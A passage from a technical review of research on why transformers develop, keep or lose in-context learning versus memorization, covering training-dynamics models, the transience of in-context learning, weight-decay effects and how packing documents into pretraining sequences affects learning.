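With 100 items, this is 1 percent at *β* = 0, 60 percent at *β* = 5, and more than 99 percent at *β* = 10.

Both numbers start near zero. Early in training, they grow according to

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^{\beta} - c_2 w\right), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\, w\, e^{\beta},$$

where *t* is training time and *c*<sub>2</sub> lies between 0 and 1. At first *w* grows slowly, because the matching item is only one of 100. The growth of *β* is proportional to *w*, since finding the right item is useless while its label hardly affects the answer. But as *β* rises, *e*<sup>*β*</sup> speeds up the growth of both, so ICL appears suddenly after a long wait.

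The factor *c*<sub>1</sub> connects the two parts. It is the average probability that the perceptron alone gives to the wrong label. It starts at about 0.5 and falls to 0.01 once the perceptron gives the right label a probability of 99 percent. Both *w* and *β* then grow 50 times more slowly than they would if *c*<sub>1</sub> were still 0.5. Memorizing therefore removes the errors from which ICL would have developed, while ICL has almost no effect on memorizing until it appears.

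If the network could not memorize at all, ICL would take a time of about

$$t_{\text{ICL}} \approx N\sqrt{2\pi}\,e^{-\beta_0},$$

where *β*<sub>0</sub> is the starting value of *β*. When the network also memorizes, ICL appears only if

$$t_{\text{ICL}} < 2\int_0^\infty c_1\,dt.$$

The right side is the total learning time that memorizing leaves for ICL. It increases with the number of pairs, because the perceptron takes longer to memorize them. Nguyen and Reddy trained perceptrons separately and found that it grows roughly as *K*<sup>0.7</sup>. The threshold *K*\* should therefore depend on the length of the context:

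$$K^* \propto N^{1/0.7} \approx N^{1.43}.$$

In training runs of the original network with different context lengths, the threshold grew as the context length to the power 1.41, so doubling the context raises the threshold about 2.7 times. A longer context delays ICL, which gives the network more time to memorize.

The theory also explains why runs with different random seeds can end differently. Because of the factor *e*<sup>−*β*₀</sup>, lowering the starting value *β*<sub>0</sub> from 0 to −0.5 makes the wait for ICL 65 percent longer, which can decide the outcome when ICL and memorization would develop at about the same time. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks with 9,666 pairs, and most either developed ICL fairly early or failed to develop it in 450,000 steps. Kirsch and colleagues had seen a similar split near 6,000 tasks.

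A less obvious prediction concerned the balance of labels. Because the context includes a copy of the target, its more common label is slightly more likely to be right, which gives *w* an early push in the right direction. When Nguyen and Reddy removed this push by giving every context exactly 50 of each label, the threshold rose greatly and many runs never developed ICL.

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* supports the idea that a network has separate parts for in-context learning and memorizing. In its two-layer transformer, training changed the weights mostly along four directions, three for in-context learning and one for memorizing. Training only along these four directions gave results similar to training all the weights.

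But memorizing can also help in-context learning. In one of Kirsch and colleagues' experiments, the loss barely fell for about 35,000 steps before the network learned a general method, and this plateau lasted longer with more tasks. When they used the same assignment of labels in part of each batch, which gave the network something easy to memorize, the plateau disappeared. Nguyen and Reddy's model does not show this effect.

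### How ICL can win the race and still disappear

After ICL appears, memorizing continues very slowly. Nguyen and Reddy show that weight decay, a steady pull of the weights toward zero during training, can then eliminate ICL. If the pull acts on *w* with strength *λ*, the loss is approximately

$$L \approx c_3\,e^{-w} + \frac{\lambda}{2}w^2.$$

Here *c*<sub>3</sub> measures how much the perceptron still has to memorize. It is 1 for a perceptron that favors neither label, and it falls toward zero as memorizing progresses. The first term favors a large *w*, because copying the right label reduces the error. The second favors a small one. They balance when

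$$w\,e^{w} = \frac{c_3}{\lambda}.$$

With *λ* = 0.001 and *c*<sub>3</sub> = 1, *w* settles at about 5.2, and the factor *e*<sup>−*w*</sup> slows memorizing to roughly 1/190 of its former speed. When *c*<sub>3</sub> has fallen to 0.001, *w* is about 0.57. When *c*<sub>3</sub> reaches 0.00001, *w* is 0.01, so the copied label has almost no effect on the answer.

Without weight decay on *w*, the model keeps its ICL. In the original network, ICL faded only when Nguyen and Reddy applied much stronger weight decay to the attention layer than to the perceptron. Larger networks often use the same weight decay for all their weights, which makes the effect harder to predict.

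### Weighing fit against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, ask why a network that can't memorize everything learns the method that works on new tasks instead of some other imperfect method. They use rational analysis, an approach from cognitive science that explains behavior as the best response to a problem given the learner's limits. Biologists reason similarly when they ask which strategy would leave the most offspring, without modeling the nerves that produce it.

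Their model treats a network's prediction as a weighted average of two ideal predictions. One comes from a memorizing method that allows only for the training tasks, and the other from a general method that allows for any task. The weight on memorizing is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}, \qquad \eta = \gamma\,t^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta C,$$

where *t* is the number of training steps, Δ*L* is how much lower the memorizing method's loss is on the training tasks, and Δ*C* is a penalty for its greater complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate complexity by compressing the computer code and data that each method requires.

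Early in training, the complexity penalty dominates and the network uses the general method. The advantage of memorizing then builds up over time. Setting *η* to zero gives the time at which memorizing takes over:

$$t^* = \left(\frac{\Delta C}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

More tasks raise Δ*C*, because the memorizing method has to store each one. They can also shrink Δ*L*, because the two methods' predictions become more similar. If *α* were 0.5, doubling the ratio of Δ*C* to Δ*L* would make the takeover come four times later. In a task of drawing balls from urns, the delay did grow faster than the number of urns. If Δ*L* is close to zero, the takeover may never happen.

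Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the model's three adjustable numbers (*α*, *γ* and an exponent inside the complexity penalty) to part of the results, then used the model to predict the rest. In regression, it accounted on average for 97 percent of the variation in the transformers' predictions, and it also did well on the urns and on a version of Nguyen and Reddy's task. This is strong evidence that networks behave as if training weighed loss against complexity, but it doesn't show what in training produces this behavior. Wurgaft and colleagues also acknowledge that compression is only a rough guide to how hard a method is for a transformer to implement.

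*Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning* (Bryan Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that learns two predictors, one using only what it has stored and the other using only the labels in the context. For each input, the model relies on whichever predictor has the lower expected error. This is close to the simple rule for animals, which compares how reliable experience is with how fixed the best action is.

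The stored predictor improves with practice. For an item that has appeared *n* times and could have any of *C* labels, its avoidable error is about

$$\frac{C-1}{2}\cdot\frac{\log n}{n}.$$

With ten labels, the memory predictor's error is 0.21 after an item has appeared 100 times and 0.03 after 1,000. The context predictor's error has a minimum that depends on how many labels in the context are irrelevant. In one of the paper's illustrations, where four of the eight labels are irrelevant, that minimum is about 0.13. Context may therefore be more accurate for rare items, while memory is more accurate for common ones.

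Bryan Chan and colleagues trained small transformers on five common classes and five rare ones. As they enlarged the training set, in-context learning (ICL) disappeared first for the common classes and later for the rare ones, so networks trained on intermediate amounts of data used both memorization and ICL. With 95 rare classes, ICL persisted at larger training set sizes, and when the items were noisy enough to make memorizing unreliable, it didn't disappear at all. Each network trained for the same number of steps, so these results show the effect of more data, not longer training.

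They also trained Gemini Nano 1, a small language model from Google, to memorize where eight people lived. Before this training, if the prompt placed a person in a different city, the model always answered with that city. Afterward, it sometimes gave the memorized city instead. The test was very small, but it shows that memorizing a fact can make a language model less likely to follow context that contradicts it.

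### Which observations separate the explanations

All three explanations attribute the threshold mainly to memorizing becoming harder, not to ICL becoming easier. Several findings fit all of them. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorized more, which could reflect more room, faster memorizing or a smaller penalty for complexity. Raventós and colleagues found that stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, and this too has an explanation in each account. Other observations are more informative:

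| Observation | Limited capacity | Race | Fit against complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICL appears although the network has room to memorize everything | Not expected | Expected | Expected |
| Only the random seed decides whether a run develops ICL | Not expected | Expected near the threshold | Not expected |
| ICL appears first and memorizing later replaces it | Not expected | Expected with enough weight decay on ICL | Expected |
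| ICL lasts however long training continues | Expected | Expected without such weight decay | Expected only if memorizing reduces the loss very little |

The first observation counts against limited capacity in Nguyen and Reddy's network. Their perceptron could memorize as many as 50,000 pairs, five times the threshold. They don't rule out a capacity limit in other networks. The second observation favors the race over the trade-off, because the formula for *η* has no term for the random starting weights, so it gives the same answer for every run.

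The evidence is mixed on whether varied data keeps a network from drifting toward memorizing during long training. When Raventós and colleagues trained small networks on up to 1,024 tasks, the networks first approached ridge regression and then turned back toward memorizing. The turning point came about 40 percent later each time the number of tasks doubled. Above the threshold, the networks did not turn back even after 2 million steps, four times the usual length. But in the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift toward memorizing even when diversity was high.

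### Two thresholds in one network

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found evidence for both a race and a capacity limit in the same network, at different levels of data diversity. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from *K* Markov chains, random processes in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. A network can predict the next state by counting what followed the current state earlier in the sequence, which works for any chain, or by identifying the chain and retrieving its probabilities from the weights.

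Gibson and colleagues cut connections one at a time and traced a separate circuit for each method, although both circuits use the first attention layer to look up the preceding state. The counting circuit is a form of induction head. The memorizing circuit converts each pair of neighboring states into a list of numbers, averages the lists, and uses the average to retrieve the right chain. When they replaced the average from one chain's sequence with the average from another's, the network's predictions followed the second chain.

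The first threshold was at about 94 chains. Below it, the network memorized the chains before an induction head could form. Two interventions showed that the threshold depended on the relative speed of these two processes. Slowing the induction head's development, without changing the network's design, roughly doubled the threshold, which means a fixed limit on storage did not set it. Speeding up memorization, by giving the network the identity of the current chain, raised the threshold tenfold.

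Above 94 chains, the induction head formed first, and the time it took barely depended on the number of chains. Memorizing could still replace it later, but the delay grew steeply as the number of chains approached a second threshold of about 7,000. In the fitted curve, halving the remaining distance to this threshold roughly quadruples the delay. Above the threshold, Gibson and colleagues expect the network to keep using the context indefinitely.

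They attribute this second threshold to the memorizing circuit's limited capacity. In a simplified version of the circuit, removing one layer from the part that retrieves the probabilities cut the limit by a factor of ten, while adding a layer to the part that processes the pairs barely changed it. The exact limit is uncertain because the training loss keeps falling slowly, and a network that appears to have settled on ICL might still memorize later. An estimate based on the share of chains that the network memorized put the limit nearer 5,000.

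A second threshold could also explain the conflicting results on long training. A network just below that threshold would return to memorizing so slowly that even a run of 2 million steps might not reveal the change, and a network above it would never return to memorizing.

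## Why in-context learning fades in long training runs

A network can lose in-context learning (ICL) long after developing it, even while its training loss is still falling, which researchers call transience. Transience is unsurprising when some training queries have no match in the context, because a network can answer those only by memorizing. But in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that ICL also fades when the context contains the answer to every training query.

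### Runs of 50 million steps

Singh and colleagues used the same 12-layer design and 1,600 handwritten characters as Stephanie Chan and colleagues. Every training sequence was bursty, so a network could answer every query by either in-context learning (ICL) or in-weights learning (IWL). The earlier experiments had stopped after 500,000 steps, before ICL reached its peak, so Singh and colleagues trained for up to 50 million steps.

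ICL peaked and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the IWL probe slowly rose. The networks still answered the training queries correctly and their loss kept falling, so neither training accuracy nor loss showed the decline. Repeated data can't explain the decline, because a run of 50 million steps includes only 1.6 billion sequences out of roughly 10<sup>27</sup> possible ones.

Singh and colleagues then varied the network and the data:

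| Change | Peak of ICL | Decline after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| More layers | No consistent effect (lower with 18 layers than with 12) | About as fast |
| Wider network | Higher | Slower |
| More classes | Higher | Slower |
| 20 drawings per class instead of 10 | Higher | Faster |
| Zipf exponent of 1 | Much later | Slow |
| Zipf exponent of 2 | ICL never appeared | – |

The number of classes affected in-context learning more than the number of images did. In one comparison, two networks each trained on 256,000 images, one with 12,800 classes of 20 images and the other with 1,600 classes of 160. In-context learning was stronger and lasted longer in the network with more classes, perhaps because each class appeared less often.

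A Zipf exponent of 1 may help for the same reason, because it makes most classes rare. Stopping such a run at the right time leaves a network that can both learn in context and recall memorized labels. At an exponent of 2, the ten most common classes make up about 94 percent of appearances, so memorizing a few labels is enough to answer most queries.

ICL also fades on data other than handwriting. Singh and colleagues replaced the images with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words and word fragments in Meta's LLaMA language models. They grouped similar embeddings into 3,200 classes of five. In all eight datasets built this way, ICL faded whenever it appeared, and sooner than with the characters. For one set of starting weights, it didn't appear at all. The task was still to label items, so this experiment doesn't show that ICL fades in models trained on text.

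Additional probes showed that the standard ones can miss the start of the change. One probe swapped the labels of two familiar classes, so that the context contradicted what the network had memorized. In shorter runs with 12,800 classes, ICL was already declining on this probe while the standard ICL score showed no decline. Another probe tested whether the network could recall a memorized label when that label appeared in the context next to the wrong image. Accuracy rose earlier on this probe than on the IWL probe, where the context did not contain the right label. The networks were apparently using the context to help retrieve what they had memorized.

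### What replaces in-context learning

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied how in-context learning fades by reproducing the effect in a much smaller network (*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*). The network had two attention layers with eight heads each and no perceptron layers. The data had 12,800 classes, and each context contained only two labeled images, one of them from the query's class.

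They used four probes. Suppose that a hook always had the label 412 in training and a cross always had the label 87. The query is a hook:

| Probe | Context | What the answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| ICL | A hook labeled 0 and a cross labeled 1 | 0 is right, and only the context can show this |
| IWL | Two other characters with their usual labels | 412 is right, and the network must produce it from memory |
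| CIWL | Two other characters, one of them mislabeled 412 | 412 is right, and the network can recognize it among the labels in the context |
| Flip | A hook labeled 87 and a cross labeled 412 | 87 indicates ICL, and 412 indicates a memorized association |

By the end of training, in-context learning had disappeared. The network scored 98.7 percent on the CIWL probe when only the two labels in the context counted as possible answers. But even after a run 16 times as long, its accuracy on the IWL probe was only 0.08 percent, ten times the chance rate. The network could pick out the right label from the context but almost never produced a label that wasn't there.

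Singh and colleagues call this strategy context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL). The weights determine which label is right, but the network finds and copies that label from the context. This was enough during training because the context always contained the right label. The change is therefore less complete than genetic assimilation, in which a trait comes to develop without the environmental cue it once needed.

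The change was also gradual. ICL and CIWL coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, while the model's answers on the Flip probe shifted from the label in the context to the memorized one.

### The first layer changes, the second stays

In an induction head, the first layer links each label to the image before it, and the second layer finds the image that resembles the query and copies that image's label.

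The second layer works much the same way under CIWL. The query still attends to a label, which the network copies. But the first-layer heads now attend from each label's position to the label itself instead of the preceding image, so it no longer matters which image the label accompanies. Singh and colleagues believe that the first layer comes to convert each label into something like a typical image of its class, though they could not verify this directly. This would let the second layer keep comparing images with the query.

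Singh and colleagues located the change with two experiments that combined layers from copies of the network saved throughout training. First, they put the second layer from the end of training into each earlier copy. Except early in training, before ICL had formed, the combined networks behaved much like the originals, and those from the ICL phase still used ICL. Next, they combined the first layer from one point in training with second layers from later points, and the network behaved as it had at the earlier point. The shift from ICL to CIWL therefore happened almost entirely in the first layer.

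Other interventions confirmed that the second layer depends on the first. When the researchers removed the first layer's contribution to what the second layer matches against the query, accuracy on the CIWL probe fell from 98.7 to 57.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Removing its contribution to what the second layer copies had a similar effect.

It is less clear how eight small second-layer heads can store associations for 12,800 classes. The heads behave alike on average but differ on individual sequences. Sharpening one head's attention improved its performance when it was the only active head, but often harmed the network's performance when the others were active too. This suggests that the associations are spread over several heads in overlapping form, though Singh and colleagues consider the evidence preliminary.

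### Why in-context learning appears first

Networks learn ICL faster when memorizing also works, which may help explain why ICL develops at all even though CIWL wins in the end. When Singh and colleagues made memorizing useless by assigning labels at random in every sequence, the network got stuck on a long plateau and learned ICL much more slowly than it had on the ordinary data.

They then repeated the experiment with the finished second layer from the ordinary run held fixed, and the network learned ICL quickly. Learning both layers of an induction head from scratch takes a long time, but on ordinary data the network can develop a useful second layer through CIWL, which ICL can then use.

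That second layer came from a network that had gone through an ICL phase, which might explain why it helped. To rule this out, Singh and colleagues trained another network on a task that only CIWL could solve and took its second layer at different points in training. Second layers taken after about 10 million to 32 million sequences still made ICL possible. Earlier ones had probably not developed enough, and later ones were probably too specialized.

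Whether ICL appears also depends on whether CIWL has formed first. When the researchers moved this second network to the ordinary data early in its training, ICL appeared for a while and then faded. When they moved it after CIWL had fully formed, ICL never appeared. This may explain why networks trained on fewer classes often fail to develop ICL, since they can learn CIWL too quickly.

Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition." They also found evidence against two simpler explanations. The first is that ICL is a necessary step on the way to CIWL, but CIWL developed without ICL at about the usual speed when they stopped the first-layer heads from attending to the preceding image. The second is that the random starting weights happen to be close to an ICL solution, but ICL still appeared, only slightly later, when they disabled the three first-layer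 heads that had contributed most to it and restarted from the same weights.

### A toy model with shared parts

To see whether these ingredients were enough to produce the rise and fall, Singh and colleagues built a model with no images or attention. It has four lists of numbers. The lists **b** and **c** stand for the second layer, which both strategies use. The list **a** stands for the first layer in its ICL role, and **d** for the first layer in its CIWL role. Multiplying together the three lists that a strategy needs gives *P* = **a** ⊗ **b** ⊗ **c** for ICL and *R* = **d** ⊗ **b** ⊗ **c** for CIWL. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the others. An asterisk marks the values that *P* and *R* should have, so the errors of the two strategies are

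$$E_{\text{ICL}} = \lVert P^* - P\rVert^2,$$

$$E_{\text{CIWL}} = \lVert R^* - R\rVert^2.$$

The double bars with the exponent mean summing the squares of all the numbers inside. Because the lists are multiplied together, a strategy works only when all three of its parts are in place. Gradient descent adjusts the four lists to reduce the loss

$$L = (E_{\text{ICL}} + \mu)\,E_{\text{CIWL}} + \alpha\,\lVert \mathbf{a}\otimes\mathbf{d}\rVert^2.$$

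The two errors are multiplied because either strategy can solve the task, so reducing either error reduces the loss. The constant *μ* gives CIWL an advantage in the long run because it leaves some loss even when ICL is perfect. The last term represents competition. It is zero only if **a** or **d** is zero, which reflects how hard it is to use the first layer in both roles at once. CIWL is slower to learn because **d** has 160 numbers, while the other lists have 20 each.

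Singh and colleagues set *μ* and *α* to 0.1. If we scale each error to be 1 when its strategy is absent, and the sum in the competition term to be 1 when both strategies are complete, the loss is:

| Strategies in place | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 + 0.1) × 1 + 0 | 1.1 |
| ICL only | (0 + 0.1) × 1 + 0 | 0.1 |
| Both | (0 + 0.1) × 0 + 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CIWL only | (1 + 0.1) × 0 + 0 | 0 |

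ICL develops first because it has less to learn, and it removes most of the loss. The factor in front of *E*<sub>CIWL</sub> then falls from 1.1 to 0.1, which makes the push toward CIWL 11 times weaker, but **d** keeps growing slowly. As CIWL improves, the loss depends less on ICL and the competition term pushes **a** toward zero, so ICL fades even though it is still as accurate a method as before.

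The simulations followed this course for most random starting values, though a few stayed stuck on the initial plateau. In the simulations, CIWL also got briefly worse while ICL was forming. Singh and colleagues then went back to the real network and found the same small, brief rise in its loss on the CIWL probe. They had designed the model to reproduce the rise and fall of ICL, but not this detail, so the match is some evidence that the model captures more than that pattern.

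If *μ* is zero, the push toward CIWL vanishes once ICL is complete, and ICL persists. So the model predicts that ICL will last if it develops faster than CIWL and ends up just as accurate. In the ordinary data, ICL has to match the query to a different drawing of the same character, while CIWL links the query to a label that never changes. Singh and colleagues removed this disadvantage by making the matching image in the context identical to the query. Each class still had 20 drawings across the training data, so memorizing was no easier or harder than before.

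ICL then persisted in the small network. It also showed no sign of declining when they repeated the test with the 12-layer network from 2023, using three identical copies of the query in a context of eight images. The evidence from this larger network is weaker, because ICL fades so slowly in it that even the comparison run with different drawings still had some ICL left. But Bratulić and colleagues also found that ICL faded less when the context contained exact copies of the query.

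### Inexact matching and competition

In 2023, Singh and colleagues had suggested that ICL loses out because attention is soft. It spreads over all the items in the context, so some of it always goes to the wrong ones. The model by Bryan Chan and colleagues makes this precise. Their context predictor averages the labels in the context, giving more weight to items that resemble the query. If *k* of the *L* labels are wrong, the share of the prediction that goes to wrong labels is at least

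$$\frac{k}{k + (L-k)\,e^{2\sqrt{B}}},$$

where *B* limits how sharply the predictor can distinguish between items. (This leaves out a small constant that they add to keep the loss finite.) With one wrong label out of two, the minimum is 12 percent for *B* = 1 and 0.25 percent for *B* = 9. It never reaches zero. These figures also assume that the right item is identical to the query and the wrong one is as different as possible. When the right item is merely similar, more of the prediction goes to the wrong label.

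Small errors in a network's predicted probabilities add to its loss even if it always gives the right answer. A network that assigns the right label a probability of 99 percent has a loss of 0.01, and one that assigns it 99.99 percent has a loss of 0.0001. Gradient descent can therefore continue to favor another strategy with lower loss after accuracy has reached 100 percent.

Soft attention can't be the whole reason, though, because CIWL also uses attention to find its label. In the two-layer network, the second-layer heads directed only about 80 percent of their attention to the right label even at the end of training. Differences between drawings of the same character better explain CIWL's advantage, and the experiment with identical images directly supports this explanation.

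An advantage in accuracy explains why CIWL develops, but not why ICL disappears. In the toy model, the two could coexist at no loss if *α* were zero. Two findings suggest that they compete: the first-layer heads changed from one role to the other, and ICL faded more slowly in wider networks. When Singh and colleagues trained networks on data that only one strategy could solve, more width consistently improved IWL but not ICL. The slower fading is therefore hard to attribute to better ICL, and they suggest that a wider network has more room for both strategies.

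Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, widened the image encoder instead. They increased its output from 64 numbers to 512, then compressed it to 64 before it reached the transformer. This nearly eliminated ICL and greatly improved IWL. Extra width thus seems to help ICL only where the two strategies share space. In the encoder, it mostly makes individual images easier to recognize and memorize.

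### Weight decay can preserve ICL or remove it

Weight decay removed ICL in Nguyen and Reddy's experiments but preserved it in the 2023 experiments by Singh and colleagues. Where the researchers applied it explains much of the difference:

| Experiment | Where weight decay acted | Effect on ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Nowhere | Faded |
| Singh and colleagues | All weights, at moderate strength | Persisted |
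| Singh and colleagues | Only the perceptron layers or only the image encoder | Faded less |
| Singh and colleagues | Only the attention layers | Faded |
| Nguyen and Reddy | Much more strongly on attention than on the perceptron | Faded |

Attention does the matching that in-context learning requires, while the perceptron layers and the image encoder probably do much of the memorizing. Weight decay hinders whichever strategy depends on the weights it is applied to, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other.

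Weight decay that acts equally on all weights should favor the strategy that can work with smaller weights. Singh and colleagues infer that this was in-context learning (ICL) in their network. As they increased the weight decay, the decline of ICL leveled off, and in-weights learning (IWL) began to fade instead. Above a strength of 0.0001, however, ICL faded again and IWL never developed, probably because the network could no longer learn either strategy well. The balance could also differ in a task with fewer labels to memorize, so the result for equal weight decay may not carry over to other networks.

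ICL faded without any weight decay in the experiments of Singh and colleagues, but not in those of Nguyen and Reddy. A likely reason is that Nguyen and Reddy always put an exact copy of the target in the context, which makes *μ* in the toy model close to zero. Memorizing would then have no lasting advantage, so ICL would disappear only if something else, such as strong weight decay on attention, worked against it. Neither study tested this explanation by varying both the weight decay and how closely the context matched the target in the same network.

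Weight decay also acts slowly. Chen and colleagues trained networks for only 100,000 steps, and those with weight decay did worse than ordinary transformers. They suggest weight decay may take around 10 million steps to help. Even in the long runs where it preserved in-context learning, the networks had little or no in-weights learning, so weight decay only changed which ability survived.

### Other tasks, and a case where ICL returned

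Singh and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that reproduced the fading in other settings, one by He and colleagues on modular arithmetic and one by Anand and colleagues. *Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) reproduced it in a network with a single attention layer followed by a perceptron. Each context contained 30 points on a sphere, and each point had the label of the nearest of five hidden centers.

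The result depended on the number of sets of centers used in training. With two sets, the network memorized them right away and did badly on new ones. With 4, 8 or 16, it first learned to handle new sets and then lost this ability. With 512 or 2,048, it kept the ability much longer. At the peak of ICL, the weights resembled a solution the researchers had derived mathematically, which compares the query with each point in the context. By the end of the run with 16 sets, the weights no longer resembled that solution.

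Even a memorizing network needs the context in this task to work out which stored set applies. As with CIWL, the network still uses the context after ICL fades, but it can no longer learn anything new from it.

ICL can return after it fades. When Singh and colleagues added perceptron layers to their two-layer network and trained it on 12,800 classes with five drawings each, ICL faded and later came back. They did not explain why. The return made it hard to determine the final strategy of networks with perceptron layers, which is partly why they chose to analyze networks without them. A run that appears to have settled on one strategy may still change if training continues.

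### Networks that grow or repeat their layers

In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) asked whether the way a network gets its depth affects how long in-context learning lasts. A grown network starts with few layers and later duplicates some of them. The copies then train independently. A looped network applies the same layers several times, so every pass uses the same weights.

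The grown and looped networks trained on Omniglot for 40 million steps without weight decay, and every sequence could be solved from the context. The grown network had four layers at first, eight after 50,000 steps and 12 after 100,000. The looped network applied the same four layers three times. Ordinary networks with four and 12 layers were trained for comparison.

ICL rose early and then gradually declined, as it had in 2023. But the grown and looped networks retained more of it than the ordinary 12-layer network and developed less IWL. When Kapl and colleagues reassigned the labels in every sequence, so that only ICL worked, the grown and looped networks also learned it sooner than the ordinary one, though all the networks reached nearly 100 percent within a million steps.

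The grown network ended up about as good at ICL and IWL as the ordinary four-layer network it had started from. For more than 99 percent of the training run, it had 12 independent layers, and so as many weights for memorizing as the ordinary 12-layer network. Its behavior therefore seems to depend on how training began. The looped network retained about as much ICL as the grown one but developed much less IWL. Having only four distinct layers can't fully explain this, since the ordinary four-layer network had the same number and developed more IWL.

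Studies have found different effects of depth on ICL. In 2023, Singh and colleagues ran each setting twice and saw no clear trend. Kapl and colleagues averaged four runs and found that ICL lasted longer with four ordinary layers than with 12. Chen and colleagues, however, found that 12-layer networks were better at ICL than four-layer ones after 100,000 steps. The best depth may depend on the data and on when researchers measure ICL.

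Kapl and colleagues also examined language models of up to 3 billion parameters. In the largest grown model, the 12 strongest induction heads all descended from four heads in the original four-layer network, and ten of them came from two of those four. Removing induction heads impaired the use of context more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary model. One possible explanation for the Omniglot results is that growing a network copies its early ICL machinery into many layers, making it harder for memorization to displace. The language model experiments don't test this directly, because all the models improved at tasks with worked examples during training.

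### Separating the query from the context

Chen and colleagues looked for a design that would keep both in-context learning (ICL) and in-weights learning (IWL). Ordinary transformers with good IWL represented queries in clear groups for different characters, while those with good ICL represented the same character in clearly different ways when its context gave it different labels. Transformers rarely did both, which Chen and colleagues attribute to storing both kinds of information in the same place.

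Their design, CoQE, processes the two separately. An image encoder converts the query into a list of numbers, *φ*(*q*), without using the context. The network also stores a list of numbers *ω*<sub>*k*</sub> for each label *k*. If that label appears in the context, a transformer computes a new list from the examples there, which temporarily replaces the stored one. The score for each label is then

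$$s_k = \langle \omega_k, \phi(q)\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. If the context labels a hook 0, for example, the transformer can compute a list for label 0 that gives hooks a high score, without changing the stored associations of the other labels.

Separation alone did not solve the problem, however. During training, the lists computed from the context became more and more like the stored ones, and ICL was lost again. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues added random noise to the scores during training and increased its variability over time. They adjusted its initial average level:

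| Initial noise level | ICL accuracy (chance is 50%) | IWL accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 55.1% | 99.6% |
| 3 | 81.9% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 91.2% | 89.3% |
| 9 | 86.0% | 72.6% |

At a noise level of 5, CoQE's in-context learning (ICL) dipped slightly between 10,000 and 30,000 steps and then recovered. Changing the noise still improved either ICL or in-weights learning (IWL) at the expense of the other, but CoQE could be good at both. Ordinary transformers managed this only under narrow conditions. When Chen and colleagues replaced the images with embeddings from newer Llama models, ordinary transformers stayed at chance on ICL, while CoQE reached 65 to 80 percent. Its IWL accuracy was only two or three percentage points lower than theirs.

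They also adapted the idea to GPT-2, an older language model, by preventing the words of an arithmetic question from attending to the facts given before it. After brief further training on ordinary numbers, the modified model was substantially better at problems with letters in place of numbers, where it had to take the answer from the given facts. It still sometimes used the wrong fact.

This design needs a clear division between context and query, which ordinary text often lacks, and its theory covers only single-value answers. The Omniglot runs lasted only 100,000 steps. In the 2023 experiments, ICL had not yet peaked after 500,000 steps, so we don't know whether CoQE would keep both abilities over tens of millions of steps.

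## Evidence from language models and natural text

When Singh and colleagues replaced handwritten characters with word embeddings, in-context learning (ICL) still faded, but their networks only labeled items. A language model instead predicts each next word in a huge collection of documents. It can predict some of those words only from the context, some only from information stored in its weights, and many from either.

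### Frequencies, bursts and meanings in text

Text has the main properties that favored ICL on Omniglot. Word frequencies are roughly Zipfian, and words come in bursts. *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (Zhao, Qu et al., 2024) gives the example of a medical term that is common in medical articles and rare elsewhere. *Eliciting In-Context Learning in Vision-Language Models for Videos* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2023) adds that one word can have several senses and several words can share a meaning.

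Repetition is less dependable in text than on Omniglot, where a character that reappeared in a sequence kept its label. Aoyama and colleagues describe repetition by its frequency, the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) that repeat an earlier token, and its reliability, the share of those repeats that are followed by the same token as the first occurrence. In one of their examples, four of ten tokens are repeats and two of those four are followed by the same token as before, so frequency is 0.4 and reliability is 0.5. A model that always copied the token that followed the first occurrence would be right after half of the repeats.

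### Packing related documents together

Developers usually train language models on sequences of fixed length and fill each one with several unrelated documents. Zhao and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens and varied how they chose the documents for each sequence. They picked documents at random, took them all from one source (such as Wikipedia), or used a search method to group similar ones. In a fourth version, each token could attend only to its own document.

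They measured burstiness by the Zipf exponent within a sequence, which differs from the exponent for a language as a whole. A lower exponent within a sequence means more burstiness. They tested in-context learning by giving worked examples for seven text classification tasks, and tested recall of facts with two sets of general knowledge questions.

| Sequence length | Documents in a sequence | Zipf exponent within a sequence | ICL accuracy | Fact recall |
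|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | Random | 2.122 | 63.5% | 10.3% |
| 2,048 tokens | Same source | 2.119 | 65.0% | 11.1% |
| 2,048 tokens | Similar | 2.107 | 70.9% | 11.3% |
| 2,048 tokens | Attention limited to one document | 2.119 | 70.5% | 11.6% |
| 8,192 tokens | Random | 1.976 | 62.4% | 8.0% |
| 8,192 tokens | Same source | 1.951 | 66.0% | 7.9% |
| 8,192 tokens | Similar | 1.925 | 69.5% | 8.2% |
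| 8,192 tokens | Attention limited to one document | 1.952 | 71.2% | 11.0% |

Packing similar documents together improved ICL without reducing the recall of facts, whereas burstiness on Omniglot improved ICL but reduced memorization. But burstiness may not be why packing helped. Limiting attention to one document worked about as well or better, although those sequences were no burstier than the ones from a single source. Zhao and colleagues suggest that both methods help by removing distractions. Models trained without that limit directed about half of their attention to an unrelated previous document, even 256 tokens into a new one.

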